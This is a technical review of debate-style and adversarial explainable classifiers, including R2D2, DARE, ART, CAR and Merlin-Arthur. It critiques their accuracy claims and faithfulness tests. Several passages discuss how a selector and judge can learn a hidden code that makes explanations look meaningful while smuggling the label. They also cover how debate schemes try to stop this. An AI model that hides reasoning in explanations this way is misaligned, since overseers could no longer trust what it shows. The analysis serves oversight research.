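The sizes of the two changes are also hard to interpret, because the judge was trained on sums of six arguments and here received only three. Suppose all six argument vectors for some triple were identical. Removing either agent's three wouldn't change the balance of the evidence, but it would halve the sum and, by the judge's published formula, the input to the final sigmoid function. If that input drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the judge's score drops from 0.65 to 0.57. The researchers set the threshold for accepting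 a triple at whatever value gave the best accuracy on the validation data. If that threshold were 0.6, the judge would switch from accepting the triple to rejecting it, whichever agent's arguments were removed.

A threshold above 0.5 would therefore tend to reduce the number of accepted triples in both versions of the test, making the rise smaller and the fall larger. This may partly explain why the two percentages differ so much, but the paper doesn't give the threshold. A fairer test would replace the missing arguments with three random paths from the same starting node, so the judge still receives six.

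### Removing or swapping one path at a time

Changing single paths would show more. The judge scores a new set of arguments quickly, so each of these tests would cost little:

| Change | What a large shift in the judge's score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete one path | The verdict depended on this path |
| Replace a path's second step with a random one | The judge uses second steps |
| Replace DiCaprio with somebody who isn't an actor | The judge's embedding of DiCaprio matters |
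| Replace all six paths with another person's | The verdict depended on the paths and not just on the query |

When the verdict is an average over 50 debates, the tester has to make the change in every debate where the path occurs. Hildebrandt and colleagues report no such tests.

Deletion can miss a path that matters if another path contains the same information. If two arguments both include the fact that Feynman lived in Queens, deleting one may barely change the score, and Queens would wrongly appear unimportant. Six arguments have only 64 subsets, so the judge could score every subset and average each argument's effect across them, much as SHAP does for features.

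Similar problems affect other built-in explanations. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examined several neural networks that explain their own decisions about graphs, and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that some built-in explanations can have zero faithfulness on certain tasks, because they show a minimal part of the graph that is enough to tell the classes apart, whereas the measure of faithfulness requires everything that contributed to the prediction.

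Researchers have recently applied deletion and swapping to language models that work from selected evidence. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes nodes, edges or larger pieces from a graph path given to a language model, and treats a piece as important if the answer changes without it. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) alters one step of a model's reasoning at a time and counts the step as faithful only if the final answer changes. This criterion misses steps that make an answer more or less certain without changing it. R2D2's judge returns a number, so a test on R2D2 could detect these smaller effects.

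*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) gives a system for reviewing money-laundering alerts a faithfulness score, based on how well its explanations hold up when evidence is removed. The score was 0.57 with ordinary evidence retrieval and 0.76 when the system also checked its explanations against counterfactual cases. Part of this gain came from the system updating its explanation and citations more consistently, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a change in the decision itself. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), removing places mentioned in an explanation changed a recommender's predictions 1.71 times as much as removing places it didn't mention. If R2D2 displays a random debate, the same comparison would probably give a ratio close to 1, because the six displayed paths would be no more important, on average, than the other 294.

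*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) reports the most detailed results for knowledge graphs. It studies NBFNet, a neural network that finds missing objects by combining many paths through a graph. The paper's method, also called RAW-Explainer, selects a small set of edges to explain each answer. The paper then tests NBFNet with only those edges, and again with those edges removed. *Hakken* (2026), which also concerns predicted links in knowledge graphs, calls the property checked by the first test sufficiency and the second necessity.

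Kubo and colleagues' measure was the mean reciprocal rank: a correct answer in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, in third place as 1/3, and so on, and the measure is the average over all queries. With the complete graph, NBFNet reached about 0.55 on the validation queries for WN18RR, a graph of English word meanings. With up to 25 selected edges per query, the test results were:

| How the edges were selected | Only these edges | All edges except these |
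|---|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.071 |
| Random walk | 0.384 | 0.094 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.047 | 0.490 |

Removing RAW-Explainer's edges almost destroyed NBFNet's performance, but removing the edges from a random walk, which used no information about NBFNet, did nearly as much damage. The drop alone is therefore not strong evidence that RAW-Explainer found what the network relied on, and a deletion test needs a baseline. For R2D2, this could be an agent that walks at random. If deleting its paths changed the judge's score as much as deleting a trained agent's paths, the trained agent would have shown no special ability to find what the judge relies on. The measure used for RAW-Explainer also tracks the rank of the correct answer, so it partly reflects whether the edges are informative about the truth, not only whether they are faithful to the network.

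Deletion can also lower a model's score just because the remaining input is unlike its training data, a criticism that *GInX-Eval* (2023) makes of faithfulness scores for graph networks. Kubo and colleagues showed this by removing a random 10% of the edges from the NELL-995 graph. NBFNet's score fell from 0.462 to 0.130, while the score of a second version, trained on graphs with missing edges, fell only from 0.472 to 0.455. Most of the first drop must therefore have occurred because the network had not been trained on incomplete graphs, rather than because important facts were lost. On FB15k-237, the two versions differed much less, with drops of 0.020 for the first and 0.015 for the second.

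The second version of NBFNet is a different model from the first, so its reasons may differ too. R2D2 trains its own judge, so it could avoid this difficulty by leaving out arguments at random during training. The judge would then be trained on some debates with fewer than six arguments. Deletion tests would apply to the same judge that makes the decisions, and a change in its score would be easier to attribute to the missing path.

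## How accurate are classifiers that decide on opposing arguments?

A judge that receives six short arguments has less information than a classifier that can use a whole graph, so it might make more mistakes. Hildebrandt and colleagues wanted their method, R2D2, to explain itself without losing accuracy. It beat the older embedding methods on a dense graph but did clearly worse than two of them on a sparse one. In more recent systems, language models write the arguments. Arguing raised accuracy in some experiments, but in others the same model did better when researchers asked it directly for the answer.

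### R2D2 against embedding methods

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested classification on FB15k-237, which contains facts about people, films and places, and WN18RR, the graph of English word meanings. They made one plausible false triple for every true one in the test set, so random guessing would be right half the time. They compared their method with five embedding methods published between 2013 and 2018. DistMult, one of these, multiplies the vectors of the subject, relation and object number by number and adds up the products. ComplEx does much the same with complex numbers.

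The results below include R2D2+, the variant that uses TransE embeddings. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true triple gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

| | FB15k-237 accuracy | FB15k-237 ROC AUC | WN18RR accuracy | WN18RR ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.739 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.872 |
| ComplEx | 0.738 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.860 |
| SimplE | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
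| TransE | 0.673 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.732 |
| TransR | 0.612 | 0.651 | 0.721 | 0.792 |
| R2D2 | 0.751 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 0.808 |
| R2D2+ | 0.764 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.893 |

On FB15k-237, R2D2 classified about 12 more triples per thousand correctly than DistMult. R2D2's lead in ROC AUC was larger, so its scores separated true from false triples better than its accuracy at a single threshold suggests. On WN18RR, DistMult classified 78 more triples per thousand correctly than R2D2.

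Hildebrandt and colleagues suspect that R2D2 did poorly on WN18RR because that graph is sparse, with about 2.3 triples per entity compared with about 21 in FB15k-237. At a typical node the agents have few links to choose from, so their six arguments are likely to repeat the same facts. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They could, for instance, have deleted links from FB15k-237 until it was equally sparse.

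R2D2+, which combines R2D2 with TransE, caught up with DistMult on WN18RR. It reached 0.804, compared with 0.690 for TransE alone and 0.726 for R2D2 alone, so the embeddings and the paths probably contribute different information. However, this brings back the trade-off, because users can't see what the embeddings add.

Hildebrandt and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that R2D2 outperforms every baseline on both graphs and on every measure. Their table contradicts this for WN18RR, and they acknowledge in the results section that ComplEx and DistMult win there "by a significant margin". Even R2D2+ only ties with DistMult on accuracy on that graph. The abstract mentions only "several baselines". The researchers give one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so R2D2's lead of 0.012 on FB15k-237 might shrink or grow with a different random start.

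### Finding the missing object

Hildebrandt and colleagues also tested R2D2 on completing triples, although they didn't design it for this. Debating every candidate object takes a lot of computation, so they used only a few relations: profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion in FB15k-237, and two in Hetionet, which link genes to diseases and drugs to the diseases they treat. They also included MINERVA in this comparison.

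| | FB15k-237 mean reciprocal rank | FB15k-237 answer in top ten | Hetionet mean reciprocal rank | Hetionet answer in first place | Hetionet answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 0.589 | 85.3% | 0.206 | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| MINERVA | 0.580 | 85.7% | 0.174 | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| TransR | 0.543 | 81.6% | 0.144 | 4.9% | 34.0% |
| SimplE | 0.429 | 73.6% | 0.177 | 9.1% | 35.4% |

R2D2 and MINERVA practically tied on FB15k-237. On Hetionet, R2D2 ranked the right answer in the top ten much more often than MINERVA, but ranked it first slightly less often. R2D2 would therefore help a pharmacologist who wants ten candidate diseases to investigate for an existing drug, but not one who wants a single best guess. Part of R2D2's lead in the top ten may come from how candidates are ranked, since R2D2 scores all of them and MINERVA ranks only those its walks reach. This can't be the whole explanation,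 because the embedding methods also score every candidate and did no better than MINERVA in the top ten.

### From triples to sentences

These results compare R2D2 with methods from 2013 to 2018, not with current ones. Recent work on checking facts against a graph often starts from a claim in ordinary language and uses a language model to check it. FactKG, one benchmark for this task, has 108,764 claims about facts in DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Hao and Wu's PGR (2025) has a language model write a short program of graph lookups, then runs the program to get the verdict. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, PGR classified 86.82% of the FactKG test claims correctly.

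Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, reported 88.12% with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Their system, also called DARE, argues for and against each claim in a loop:

1. It looks up every triple that contains an entity from the claim, and the language model keeps the most relevant ones.
2. The model argues that these triples support the claim and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. It also argues that they refute the claim and gives a confidence for that.
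3. DARE takes the highest confidence each side has reached so far and computes the gap between the two.
4. If the gap is at least 0.5, the model compares the best argument from each side and decides. Otherwise, DARE adds the entities it has just found to its search and returns to step 1, for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where one of the languages spoken is French. In the first round, DARE finds that he was born in Canada but finds nothing about French. The confidences are 0.55 for and 0.45 against, so the search continues. In the second round, DARE looks up Canada and finds that French is one of its languages. The confidences are now 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and DARE accepts the claim.

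The paper gives the final gap as 0.85, but under the rule in step 3 it should be 0.50, which only just meets the threshold. The highest confidence against the claim is still the 0.45 from the first round. The rule also prevents DARE from correcting an early mistake. If the first round had produced 0.6 against the claim merely because evidence was missing, the gap in favor could never have exceeded 0.4, however strong the later evidence, and DARE would probably have used all five rounds before deciding.

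Unlike R2D2, DARE gives both sides the same triples instead of having them search for their own. It also has a language model write the arguments, and the model can interpret the facts, dispute their relevance or get them wrong. DARE uses the same language model for every role, without further training, and changes only the instructions.

### Does DARE have two sides?

It isn't clear whether the model assesses the two sides independently. When Li and colleagues describe the method, they say it does, using one prompt for supporting arguments and another for refuting ones. When they describe the experiments, however, they say that a single prompt produces both confidences "in a unified output". The prompt in their appendix matches the second description. In it, they instruct the model to reason step by step, then give a verdict of true or false, and then give both confidences.

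If the researchers used this prompt, the model gave its verdict before it wrote either confidence number. The number for the losing side would then mostly reflect how sure the model was of that verdict. In the first round of the Boogaard example, the two numbers add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model had made one estimate and subtracted it from 1. Running DARE with separate calls would show whether this affects accuracy.

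The prompt also instructs the model to rely on its own knowledge if the retrieved triples are irrelevant. The verdict may therefore depend on knowledge from training, while the user sees triples that did not affect it. R2D2's judge also has knowledge hidden in its embeddings, but it has no instruction to disregard the displayed evidence.

### Where does DARE's accuracy come from?

| Type of claim | Claims in test set | PGR with GPT-4o | DARE with Qwen3-8B |
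|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 1,914 | 93.30% | 94.44% |
| Existence of a relation | 870 | 93.10% | 95.23% |
| Several facts together | 3,069 | 89.95% | 87.58% |
| Chain of facts | 1,874 | 75.96% | 77.28% |
| Negated claim | 1,314 | 81.16% | 88.89% |
| All claims, as reported | 9,041 | 86.82% | 88.12% |

Weighting DARE's five results by the number of claims gives 87.8%, slightly less than the reported total, so its lead over PGR may be closer to 1 percentage point than to 1.3. Most of this lead comes from negated claims. DARE got about 102 more of these right than PGR, but it got about 73 fewer right among claims that combine several facts.

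Li and colleagues credit two-sided reasoning for the improvement on negated claims. But the prompt also includes an instruction to answer "false" if the claim is negated and the facts support the positive version. This instruction could account for some or all of the gain, and the paper doesn't report a test without it.

The researchers did remove other parts of DARE one at a time. Accuracy fell by 24.92 percentage points without two-sided reasoning, by 18.01 with only one round of retrieval, and by 15.91 when the model received all the retrieved triples instead of a selection. The first drop is weaker evidence for arguing both sides than it looks, because removing two-sided reasoning probably disrupted more than the balance of the arguments. One-sided DARE got only 63.20% right with evidence from the graph, while BERT, a much older language model, reached 65.20% after training on the claims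 alone. DARE needs two confidences to decide when to stop searching, and Li and colleagues don't explain how the one-sided version made this decision.

A more useful comparison would give Qwen3-8B the same triples over the same number of rounds and ask only for a verdict. Without it, we can't tell how much of DARE's advantage over PGR comes from the arguments, the repeated search or the newer language model. Li and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of rounds by looking at the test results. They report 80.60% for up to three rounds, 88.12% for five and 87.96% for six, and the figure for five matches the headline result. DARE also beat the best competitor on a second benchmark, by 79.26% to 72.50%, so its good performance isn't limited to FactKG. These tests all measure accuracy, not whether the written arguments reflect how the model reached its verdict or whether they help users.

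### When a model does better without the debate

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, compared arguing with simply asking. In their system, whose name stands for Adaptive Reasoning Trees, a language model writes supporting and attacking arguments about a claim. A judge, also a language model, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. It then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. ART adjusts the strengths according to these results, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into ratings. In the main experiments, each side has one argument, and the claim's score s follows from the two adjusted strengths:

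s = τ + (support − attack) · (1 − τ), if the supporting argument is stronger

s = τ − (attack − support) · τ, if the attacking argument is stronger

Here τ is the claim's initial score. If τ is 0.5, the support's strength is 0.7 and the attack's strength is 0.4, the claim's score rises to 0.65. ART accepts any claim that scores above 0.5.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on three sets of claims, about medical exam questions (MedClaim), questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The sets from StrategyQA and TruthfulQA have 500 claims each, half of them true. The strongest model in the experiments was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also asked it directly for a yes or no, and asked it to reason step by step before answering:

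| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedClaim | 76.0% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| StrategyQA | 81.0% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 83.6% | 79.4% |

Both simpler methods beat ART on all three sets. The differences on TruthfulQA are small enough to be due to chance, but ART's loss of about 7 points on each of the other two sets probably isn't. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the extra arguments add noise. One likely source is that ART has no graph or documents to draw on, so a model that must attack a true claim can invent facts, whereas R2D2's opposing agent can only cite what the graph contains.

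ART looks better with smaller models mainly because the researchers used the 70B model to judge those models' arguments. With Mistral-7B writing the arguments, ART reached 57.7% on MedClaim, compared with 51.4% when Mistral answered directly. But the 70B judge reached 76.0% without any arguments, so anyone who can run it would do better to ask it directly. When the four smaller models judged their own arguments, ART beat the better of the two simple prompts in only one of twelve comparisons. Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ART consistently outperforms both prompts.

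ART was also tested with deeper trees, in which each argument can have its own supporting and attacking arguments. This allows rebuttals, as in a real debate, but accuracy with the 70B model dropped to between 56.0% and 63.0%. The rebuttals themselves may not be the cause, because ArgLLM, an earlier system that builds the same kind of tree but doesn't compare arguments in pairs, scored between 67.1% and 74.8% with them. ART's pairwise comparisons seem to work badly in deeper trees.

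ART uses a fixed formula to turn the arguments' strengths into a verdict, and Wadhwa and colleagues call its explanations faithful for that reason. But the strengths come from a language model, and the formula doesn't show how the model chose them. One version of ART ignores the initial strengths and uses only the results of the comparisons. With one argument per side and a single comparison, the winner gets a strength of 1 and the loser gets 0, so this version labels the claim true whenever the judge prefers the supporting argument. The user learns which argument won but not why. The main experiments measure accuracy and don't test whether the explanations are faithful.

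### Opposition or extra computation?

Arguing did improve on a direct answer in a system called DebateCV. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, gave two language models the same evidence and told one to defend a claim and the other to refute it. The two respond to each other over several rounds, and a third model, the moderator, decides. There are four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The researchers used 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated, and compared the debate with other ways of using GPT-4o:

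| | With the fact-checkers' evidence | With automatically retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Majority vote of three | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate with a moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% |

The debate beat the single model by 11.6 points with the fact-checkers' evidence, but it beat cooperation by only 0.6 points, or three claims out of 500. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having several models work through the evidence, whether or not they oppose each other. The comparison is slightly unfair to the debate because its two debaters ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

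Opposing arguments also often kept a moderator based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from choosing a side when it had no special training. It wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims to which this verdict didn't apply, compared with 12.6% for a single model. It also wrongly returned "not enough evidence" more often, at 9.4% compared with 4.5%. This resembles false balance, except that it affects the moderator rather than a user.

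He and colleagues largely removed this bias by training the moderator on simulated debates. With the fact-checkers' evidence, the trained system reached 83.4%, against 80.4% for a single trained Llama model. But the moderator was trained first to imitate correct verdicts and then to prefer them over its own earlier mistakes, while the single model had only the first stage. After that stage alone, the debate system reached 81.2% with the fact-checkers' evidence, and with automatically retrieved evidence it did worse than the single model, at 67.2% against 70.2%. So the final lead may be due more to the extra training than to the debate.

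He and colleagues give examples of the explanations but don't test them. One example is the claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. A single model found sources that mentioned October 27, and it reported that the evidence conflicted. In the debate, the refuting side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, but the moderator rejected this reading and accepted the claim. The example shows how an opponent can reveal an ambiguity, but the researchers selected it, so it can't show how often this happens.

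The agents in *Tool-MAD* have different sources rather than opposite sides, and the paper's results suggest that the evidence matters more than the sides. On the FEVEROUS benchmark, two GPT-4o mini agents got 60.5% of claims right when they used the same type of search and 71.5% when they used different types. The paper also tested an older system by Liang and colleagues, in which the agents argue "tit for tat" without retrieving documents. Averaged over four benchmarks, this kind of debate raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 47.0% to 52.9% but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 58.4% to 45.9%.

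These figures come from only 200 claims per benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. *Tool-MAD* also scores each answer for "faithfulness", meaning how well the retrieved documents support it. This score does not measure whether the answer reflects how the model reached its decision.

These results can't reliably be combined into one estimate of what debate adds. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that each system depends on roughly a dozen design choices, such as which agents see which messages and how the debate ends. They warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't report these choices.

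The way a system selects and presents evidence can lower its accuracy before anyone argues, and one study supports presenting both sides. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, studied debates in which agents answer questions about long conversations. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. When they planted false facts that contradicted true ones, the score was 0.116 if the agents saw only the version the system ranked higher, and 0.456 if they saw both.

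But on a set of questions without planted facts, agents that received selected triples scored only 0.154, while agents that received the whole conversation scored 0.503. When the share of the relevant evidence that reached the system rose from 30% to 76%, the score rose only to 0.155. Khan and colleagues conclude that bare triples are a poor form of evidence for their agents, even when the triples contain the answer. R2D2's judge learns to work with triples, so it may not have this problem, but a language model in the same role might.

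## What does an opponent add when evidence is selected automatically?

Suppose a spam filter has two parts. A selector reads the whole email and passes on one word, and a judge sees only that word and decides whether the email is spam. Training rewards both of them whenever the judge is right. If every email in the data contains the words "Hello" and "Thanks", the two can settle on a code:

| Email | Word passed on | Judge's verdict |
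|---|---|---|
| Spam | Hello | Spam |
| Legitimate | Thanks | Legitimate |

If the selector can recognise spam, this filter is always right. But its explanations are worthless, because "Hello" and "Thanks" appear in every email, so neither word is evidence for either label. The selector's choice between them gives away the label. The earlier code, in which a selector passes on one word or two, works the same way, but this one is harder to spot because every explanation has the same length.

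Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards accurate predictions and the code produces them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a likely case in real data. An earlier method by Lei and colleagues, which selected short passages from beer reviews, tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most comments on a beer's appearance start with its colour, so the selector could nearly always find such a word. This pattern suggests a code but doesn't prove one, since drinkers may prefer some colours to others.

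An opponent can prevent these codes, but a separate judge is a simpler way to do it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a selector and a judge trained together can hide the prediction in the explanation. Their check, EVAL-X, uses a separate judge that estimates the label from any subset of the input. Because "Hello" is as common in legitimate emails as in spam, this judge could only guess the label from that word.

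### The pixel game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this kind of independent judge in *AI safety via debate*, the proposal that inspired R2D2. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then froze it so it couldn't learn a code from the players.

Two players see the whole image. One claims the true digit and the other claims a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to a total of four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, and they can only reveal pixels that contain ink. The judge picks whichever claimed digit gets the higher score. The players are search programs that simulate 10,000 continuations before each move, so they can respond to the pixels already revealed.

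| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed to one digit | Honest player wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is fair, although choosing between two digits seems easier than choosing among ten. Irving and colleagues played the game against all nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. With random pixels, the true digit would beat all nine only when the judge ranked it first, which is what the 59.4% measures. Making the liar commit to one digit matters a great deal, because otherwise the liar wins whenever the judge gives any wrong answer.

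The experiment doesn't compare the debate with an honest player who chooses all the pixels alone. That player would presumably do better still, but a liar choosing alone would usually convince the judge, so debate is useful when nobody can tell which player is honest.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because players can reveal only ink. To refute an 8, the honest player would need to reveal a blank spot where an 8 has a line. Similarly, R2D2's agents can follow only links that exist, so the opposing agent can't point out that the graph lists no American school or employer for someone.

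### An opponent that imitates the evidence

Codes become possible again when the judge learns together with the selectors, as it does in R2D2. Chang and colleagues, whose separate selections for each verdict came up earlier, added an opponent to stop them. Their method, CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalization), trains three players for each class. For the class "positive review", they are:

- A helpful selector, which receives positive reviews and picks passages that look positive.
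- A misleading selector, which receives negative reviews and also picks passages that look positive.
- A discriminator, which sees one passage and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review.

Both selectors choose passages to make the discriminator predict that the review is positive. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and 95% of the reviews in each class contain a comma. If the helpful selector always picks a comma, the misleading selector can do the same in negative reviews, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Now suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and only 5% of negative ones. If both selectors pick it wherever they can, the probability that a passage with this word came from a positive review is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. The helpful selector therefore does better with "excellent" than with a comma.

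Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let pᵢ be the share of positive reviews in which the helpful selector picks word i, and let Qᵢ be the share of negative reviews that contain it. The misleading selector's best strategy is to pick the word in a share qᵢ of negative reviews, where:

qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

The opponent copies the helpful selector until it runs out of negative reviews that contain the word, so the helpful selector benefits only from picking words that are more common in positive reviews. The proof assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of each other and the selectors pick them independently. In real text, words depend on each other; for example, "not" changes the meaning of "good". The trained networks process words in context, but the proof doesn't cover them.

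After training, CAR runs the helpful selector for each class on every review, so the user gets a passage for each verdict. In one positive review of a beer's appearance, the passage in favor was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the passage against was "really light body like water", which described how the beer felt in the mouth. The selector seems to have found no complaint about the beer's appearance and taken one from another part of the review.

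### What readers could guess from the passages

Chang and colleagues tested the passages on paid online workers, using 100 reviews for each test. They blocked out everything outside the passage. For the beer and hotel reviews, the workers had to guess which of three aspects the passage was about and whether the rating was positive or negative, so random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. A passage supporting the wrong class succeeded if the worker guessed the right aspect but the wrong rating.

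"A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization" compares CAR with two other methods. RNP, by Lei and colleagues, has a selector and a classifier that cooperate without an opponent, and it makes only one selection. POST-EXP trains selectors for a fixed classifier.

| | RNP, true class | POST-EXP, true class | CAR, true class | POST-EXP, wrong class | CAR, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
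| Beer: appearance | 54% | 46% | 59% | 28% | 41% |
| Beer: aroma | 57% | 44% | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| Beer: palate | 50% | 35% | 68% | 25% | 43% |
| Hotel: location | 66% | 55% | 74% | 34% | 41% |
| Hotel: service | 71% | 76% | 78% | 35% | 36% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 40% | 24% | 52% | 6% | 8% |

For the true class, CAR averages 62%, compared with 56% for RNP and 47% for POST-EXP. On aroma, however, CAR did 15 points worse than RNP. Each test used only 100 reviews, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results favor CAR overall, but the methods differ in other ways besides the opponent.

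For cleanliness, CAR's passages for the wrong class got 62% of readers to guess the wrong rating, but only 8% also guessed that the passage was about cleanliness. Chang and colleagues explain that comments on cleanliness tend to be short and clear, so the selector often used complaints or praise about something else. An agent that must always produce an argument will produce an irrelevant one when it has no relevant one, like the R2D2 agent that cited a person's marriage as evidence of Calvinism.

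The instructions also warned readers that a selector can reverse a passage's meaning by hiding words. If a review says "This is not bad", for example, the selector can block out "not" and leave "bad" visible. R2D2's agents have to show whole triples, so they can't do this to a single fact, but they can leave out other facts that would put it in context.

The readers didn't have to predict the discriminator's output, so the test doesn't show whether they understood the discriminator.

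### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

CAR's proof describes ideal players and doesn't provide a way to check how well real ones did. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee based on quantities they could measure on test data. The names come from a type of proof system in complexity theory. Arthur is the judge, Merlin selects features that lead him to the correct class, and Morgana selects features that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur receives one selection at a time without knowing who sent it, and he may answer "Don't know".

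In the spam example, Merlin starts by sending "Hello" to signal spam. Morgana sends the same word from a legitimate email, so Arthur wrongly calls that email spam. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to "Hello", and the code stops working. Merlin then has to find a word, such as "lottery", that Morgana can't find in legitimate emails.

Arthur needs the option to abstain. Without it, Morgana could send "Hello" every time and force him to guess, and he would often be wrong even if he knew everything about spam.

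Wäldchen and colleagues measure two things:

- **Completeness** is the probability that Arthur names the correct class when Merlin selects. It is at least 1 − ε_c in both classes.
- **Soundness** is the probability that Morgana doesn't get Arthur to name the wrong class, so "Don't know" counts as a success. Her success rate is at most ε_s in both classes.

They use these to show that Merlin's features must be informative. Their measure is average precision. Take a random email and the word that Merlin selects from it, then find another random email that contains the same word. Precision is the probability that both emails belong to the same class. If half of the emails are spam, "Hello" has a precision of 0.5, while a word that appears only in spam has a precision of 1. The guarantee is:

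precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, so it is 1 when the classes are equal in size. The other two quantities, κ and α, describe ways Arthur can look sound even though the features are poor.

α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, counting only inputs that contain a feature Merlin could have used. If Morgana searches badly, she will rarely fool Arthur even when he relies on a code. The same problem came up with R2D2, where a weak opposing path may mean that the agent searched badly.

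κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, is harder to grasp. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 images in two classes:

| Class | Six images with | One image with |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin can send a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails only for the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 6/7, or about 86%. But each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5. The fish are spread over six images in one class and packed into a single image in the other, so κ is 6.

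The guarantee gets weaker quickly as κ/α grows. Suppose the classes are equal in size and both error rates are 5%:

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 20 | 0.44 | None |

The last column uses a second inequality from the paper to convert precision into mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. 1 bit would remove that uncertainty entirely.

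### How much is the guarantee worth?

Wäldchen and colleagues can measure completeness and soundness on test data, but they have no practical way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They prove only that κ can't exceed the number of features in an input. For an email with 200 different words, κ could be as high as 200, and the guaranteed precision at error rates of 5% would then be about 0.04, far below chance. The guarantee is therefore useful only if κ is much smaller. The researchers assume it is, and conjecture that even if a dataset contains an arrangement like the fish and fruits, Merlin would struggle to find it. They also assume that α is reasonably large if Morgana's search method is at least as powerful as Merlin's. The theory covers only two classes, and every input must clearly belong to one of them.

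Their experiments give some support to these assumptions. On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but much too low when he could show only a few.

A second experiment is the best demonstration of what Morgana adds. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, and let Merlin show Arthur one column of each person's record. They also penalised Merlin for showing the column "sex":

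| Training | What Merlin did |
|---|---|
| Morgana ignored, moderate penalty | Showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, as a code |
| Morgana included, moderate penalty | Showed "sex" despite the penalty |
| Morgana included, heavy penalty | Hid "sex", and accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

With Morgana as the opponent, the classifier could discriminate openly or stop discriminating, but it couldn't discriminate in secret. The researchers first had to remove the columns for marital status and relationship, because these are strongly correlated with sex and Merlin, the selector, could use them as real evidence of it. An opponent can stop a selector from using uninformative features as a code, but not from using an informative feature as a proxy.

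The guarantee covers whether the features are informative about the true class, not how Arthur uses them. Arthur might respond to one corner of a selected image patch while the user looks at the middle, and this would not change completeness, soundness or precision.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework and selects from encodings of concepts to scale the game up. Concepts should be easier to read than scattered pixels, but the user also has to trust the model that produced them. The paper's supplement restates the guarantees for the original two-class setting.

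### Where this leaves R2D2

| | CAR | Merlin-Arthur | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know the true label in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the judge sees at once | One passage | One selection | All six paths |
| Judge can abstain | In effect, by rejecting every class | Yes | No |
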